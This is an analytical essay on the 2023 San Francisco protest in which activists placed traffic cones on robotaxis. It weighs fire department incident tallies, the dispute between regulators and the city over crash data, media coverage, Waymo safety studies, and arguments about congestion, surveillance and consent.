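Three members of Safe Street Rebel later wrote in California DSA, a publication of the Democratic Socialists of America, that they had been "aligned with the City against the state of California". The group and the City did agree about robotaxis, but the SFMTA's tweet is evidence that they didn't agree about coning.

No supervisor, mayor or CPUC commissioner seems to have commented publicly on coning itself. Aaron Peskin, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wanted robotaxis to expand in steps that depended on performance, according to Axios' *San Francisco city officials want to halt robotaxi expansion* (2023). Earlier that year, all 11 supervisors had approved a resolution on regulating robotaxi companies through matters the city controlled, such as charging and kerb space. Mayor London Breed left it unsigned, according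 to Mission Local's (2023) article on the fire department. These officials were criticising robotaxis, which does not make them supporters of coning.

### The fire department's count

Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson was the cars' bluntest critic in city government. In June 2023 she told the San Francisco Chronicle that they were "not ready for primetime" and were already affecting her department's response times, according to SFist.

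Her staff had plenty of examples. In January, a firefighter on Hayes Street shouted at a Cruise car rolling towards the hoses, banged on its hood and smashed its window to make it stop. In February, a police officer lit a flare in front of a Waymo that was moving slowly towards a fire hose, but the car kept going. Mission Local found these cases in incident reports and police footage. It also found that robotaxis getting in the way had not yet caused anyone harm.

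Officials and reporters gave several easily confused totals for such incidents. For example, an activist interviewed by Disconnect, a technology newsletter, gave the chief's count of 66 as the total for 2023, although it went back to May 2022. The table's sources include the chief's figure in Fortune (2023) and the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a presentation to the CPUC three days before its vote.

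| Count | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | May 2022 to early July 2023 | Fire department incidents involving robotaxis | Fortune |
| 44 | January to mid-July 2023 | Robotaxis entering fire scenes, running over hoses or blocking fire trucks | SFist |
| About 50 | January to 7 August 2023 | Written fire department reports of interference | City and County of San Francisco |
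| 55 | Six months to late August 2023 | Police and fire department tally of interference with rescue work | KQED |
| Almost 600 | June 2022 to August 2023 | All incidents known to the city, including collisions and unexpected stops | Axios |

The figures of 44, 50 and 55 probably come from one running tally, although the periods don't quite match. If so, the fire department logged about 1.6 cases of interference a week up to mid-July and 1.8 a week over the next six weeks. The rate hardly rose while activists were coning cars, so there is no sign that the cones made the firefighters' problem much worse. The evidence is weak because firefighters wrote in their reports that many incidents went unrecorded.

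Coning can't explain the larger total of 600 either. Even if that total included 50 coned cars, they would make up only about 8% of it.

### The CPUC's objection to the city's data

The CPUC's main dispute with the city was about crashes. In June 2023 the commission sent a 23-page letter criticising how San Francisco's transportation authority had compared robotaxis with national averages. The city had cited four Waymo collisions. The commission relied on Waymo's account, which said that another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo in three of them and that no cars touched in the fourth.

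A Reuters reporter tweeted that the commission's letter accused officials of "data manipulation". SFist found that the commission never used that phrase, though it did call the method "problematic". Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said in a video that some San Francisco politicians were willing to "make up statistics".

The commission was right that the comparison was weak. Four crashes are too few to estimate a rate, because the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about one to ten. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, added that crash rates differ a lot between driving environments, so a national average is a poor benchmark for San Francisco.

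But the point about rear-end collisions is less convincing than it looks, because national figures for human drivers also include crashes in which they were hit from behind. A comparison that leaves these crashes out for robotaxis has to leave them out for humans too. A car that brakes for no good reason may also cause such a crash without being legally at fault.

In comments on the draft approval for Cruise, SFMTA (2023) wrote that the CPUC's favourable view of Cruise's safety record "lacks foundation". Neither the city nor the CPUC had good data on the blocked streets. In its August presentation, the city said "SF doesn't know" how many unexpected stops there had been, because the companies did not disclose them.

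The California Public Utilities Commission's vote to approve Waymo's permit did not settle whether San Francisco's objections were right. *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which granted the approval, records that staff declined to treat the objections as a formal protest because the commission's rules don't allow a protest that reopens an earlier order or rests purely on policy. Staff mainly checked whether Waymo's application was complete and its passenger safety plan reasonable. San Francisco had conceded that most of the incidents it documented did not involve Waymo, though it could not tell whether Waymo drove better or just drove less.

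### What the coverage was like

Much of the early coverage treated coning as a good joke. Underscore SF (2023) wrote "We're obsessed", and Futurism's *Annoyed Residents Disabling Self-Driving Cars by Placing Traffic Cones on Their Hoods* opened with "Haha!" before giving replies from Waymo and Cruise. Boing Boing ran a short, mildly sympathetic post that mostly quoted the car site Jalopnik.

Disconnect's interview was also friendly, but more substantive. The activist said that members had got the idea at Critical Mass, a group bike ride, when they saw that a cone had disabled a car. Participants wrote California DSA's article, so it is best read as the campaign's own account. It also claims that Cruise hired private security to protect its cars, then largely withdrew the security after activists publicised it.

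In its enthusiastic coverage, Underscore SF made a serious error by writing that robotaxis "kill". A Waymo had killed a dog, but AFP's *San Francisco's race for robo-taxis cleaves sharp divide over safety* (2023) reported that no person had died in an accident involving a Cruise or Waymo car.

Reporters who went out with the group produced more mixed accounts. Reporters from Mission Local, the Guardian and NPR watched conings and also gave the companies' side. AFP interviewed a daily robotaxi passenger as well as an activist, and described the cones as "stolen", a word the group would have disputed. For the radio version of NPR's story, *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, Kerr (2023) recorded activists running up to a car and finding people inside. The passengers laughed and asked what the activists were doing, a much gentler response than the group got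 from the woman in the Waymo on 8 July.

Other outlets mocked the activists. The Drive called them "grumpy locals" in its headline, though the article itself was fairly balanced. It advised readers to take the group's claims "with a grain of salt" because the group thinks all cars are bad. That view is a reason to check the group's claims, such as the claim that a robotaxi blocked a fire engine, but it doesn't make them false.

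Electrek argued against the protest more directly, saying that coning could endanger other people, that human drivers obstruct emergency crews too, and that the activists simply feared change. But the article didn't compare how often robotaxis and human drivers obstruct emergency crews, and fear of change doesn't fit a group with so many tech workers. It also presented coning as a reaction to the August vote, although the protest had begun five weeks earlier. The top reader comment, from someone who favoured robotaxis, said the piece would have persuaded more people without the ridicule. The Deep Dive's *Activist Group Found A Way to Disable Robotaxis with A Cone* argued that the protest probably wouldn't change the commission's decision and that the stopped cars would annoy or even endanger people.

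This attention is weak evidence that people approved of coning. The 4.6 million views on one post are more than four times San Francisco's population, so most probably came from people elsewhere or from repeat viewing. The 35 or so media requests show that editors thought coning was a good story. People also share things they dislike, and The Drive found Twitter users calling the movement a "strange, anti-progress agenda".

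On 8 July a passing cyclist shouted "Good job!" and an older pedestrian told the activists he wanted "a guy driving, not a robot". But at least seven of the 13 reader comments under Mission Local's article about that night defended robotaxis, and only one or two took the activists' side. Neither the passersby nor the commenters are a representative sample of the city.

### Would robotaxis make the streets safer?

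The best argument against the campaign is that robotaxis may protect the people Safe Street Rebel wants to protect. O'Connor (2025), in *Robotaxis*, describes taking a child to school by e-bike in San Francisco and feeling safer around robotaxis than around distracted, angry or drunk drivers. Eric Newcomer put the case more strongly in The Free Press' *We Are All Bad Drivers*. He argued that about 40,000 people die in American car crashes each year, and that more will die the longer people resist the technology.

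This argument applies to the campaign's goal. Stopping ten cars for ten minutes has almost no effect on road deaths, but if robotaxis are much safer and the activists had kept them off the streets, people would have been hurt.

The evidence for the safety of Waymo's cars is now strong, but it was not available during the Week of Cone. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who worked for Waymo, compared the cars' crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, with estimates for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.78 for humans. Over the whole distance, that is about three crashes, compared with about 20 for human drivers. A count of three is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about nine, is less than half of 20. Waymo's researchers later extended the comparison to 56.7 million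 miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

Waymo has a stake in these results. The crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, so they are hard to distort, and bias is more likely in the choice of human benchmark. Only a very large bias could account for the whole 85% gap. The results also don't cover Cruise, which ran more of the robotaxis on San Francisco's streets at night in 2023.

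Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) argues that robotaxis improve safety only if they replace personal car trips on a large scale, and that total mileage in San Francisco has gone up. It is right that robotaxis can't prevent many deaths unless they replace a lot of human driving, but they can reduce injuries even if they add more driving than they replace. If a robotaxi has 15% of the human rate of injury crashes, 100 robotaxi miles carry about the same risk as 15 human-driven miles. Injuries therefore fall as long as those 100 miles, including the empty ones between passengers, replace more than 15 miles of human driving of average risk. Miles replaced from Uber trips count as much as those from personal car trips.

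Mile for mile, robotaxis take up at least as much road as human-driven cars, so switching to them wouldn't in itself reduce congestion. Tumlin uses Waymo regularly and says its cars have become better than he is at spotting hidden pedestrians, but he sees no net benefit for the city's transport system. He also objects that regulators define safety in terms of collisions, so they don't count a robotaxi stuck in a busy intersection as a safety problem.

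That kind of failure happened again in December 2025, when a blackout stranded Waymo's cars around San Francisco and blocked streets. The company would not give regulators a full account of how many had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Cyrus Hall, a software engineer, had told AFP in 2023 that he worried about glitchy software at full scale. Unlike a drunk driver, who endangers the people around one car, a software fault can affect a whole fleet at once.

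### Car dependence, surveillance and consent

The activists replied that safety was not the only issue. "It's not just about 'are they safer than a human driver?'", an organiser told the Guardian, in an interview that TechSpot quoted. Robotaxis still need wide roads, wear out tyres and carry cameras everywhere.

Their argument about car dependence is based on the record of Uber and Lyft. The activist who spoke to Disconnect said those companies had promised less traffic and fewer private cars but brought the reverse. Tumlin agreed, citing a 2018 city analysis that attributed almost half the growth in San Francisco's vehicle mileage to the two companies. This is a good reason to doubt promises about congestion, but it isn't evidence about whether a computer drives more safely than a person.

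The complaint about surveillance also has some merit. Prosecutors said Waymo's cameras had recorded every one of the 2024 slashings of its cars' tyres. The cars also film everyone else on the street.

The two sides disagree most about consent. The activists said that San Francisco had never agreed to the experiment. Newcomer replied that government officials, "the people's representatives", had licensed Waymo. Each side is right about a different electorate. California voters elect the governor, who appoints the CPUC's commissioners, while San Francisco's own elected officials wanted a slower expansion. Whether the city had consented depends on whether decisions about its streets belong to the city or the state, which better crash data can't settle.

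### Luddites and earlier tech protests

Several writers compared the activists to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. RealClearBooks' *Everyone Is a Luddite Now* (2023) noted that both came at night with iconic weapons. The Star's *Yes, many self-driving car opponents are Luddites* (2023) defended the label. The activists embraced it in California DSA, arguing that the original Luddites were fighting the devaluation of their labour. Reason's *The New Luddites Want To Pump the Brakes on Driverless Cars* (November 2025) used it to criticise robotaxi opponents generally.

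The comparison fits taxi drivers, whose union opposed the expansion, better than it fits Safe Street Rebel. Most of the group's members were not defending their own jobs, and they wanted to stop the cars without damaging them.

San Francisco's earlier protests against rental scooters and Google's buses resemble the coning more closely. Manissa Maharawal, a professor who has studied those protests, recalled protesters burning Lime scooters in front of a Google bus. The historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR that people greet all new technologies with "a combination of fascination and fear". This may describe the public's reaction to robotaxis, but it explains the activists' reaction less well, because robotaxis were a familiar sight in the city by July 2023 and the activists' main objection also applied to ordinary cars.

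### The burned Waymos of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown attacked a Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations, and someone destroyed the car by throwing a firework inside. Future of Being Human's *Setting fire to self-driving cars won’t help build a better future* (2024) mentioned the activists who had immobilised robotaxis, but called it "simply too convenient" to treat the fire as a public backlash against unwanted technology. Mayor London Breed's office called it an "isolated incident" in *Mayor London Breed on the Arson Incident of an Autonomous Vehicle*. Newcomer, who didn't mention coning, saw "simmering anger" at self-driving cars and at tech more widely.

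In June 2025 people set several more Waymos on fire, this time in Los Angeles, during protests against immigration raids. Because the protests were not about robotaxis, these fires are even harder to link to a San Francisco campaign for buses and bicycles.

There is no good evidence that coning led to the fires, though it is fair to mention them together as examples of hostility towards robotaxis. Safe Street Rebel told people to place the cone gently and check that the car was empty, and no report connects the group to either fire. It would be difficult to rule out that coning made robotaxis seem like an acceptable target. But people were attacking them before the Week of Cone. A July 2023 Futurism article mentions a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who had attacked a Waymo and its driver.
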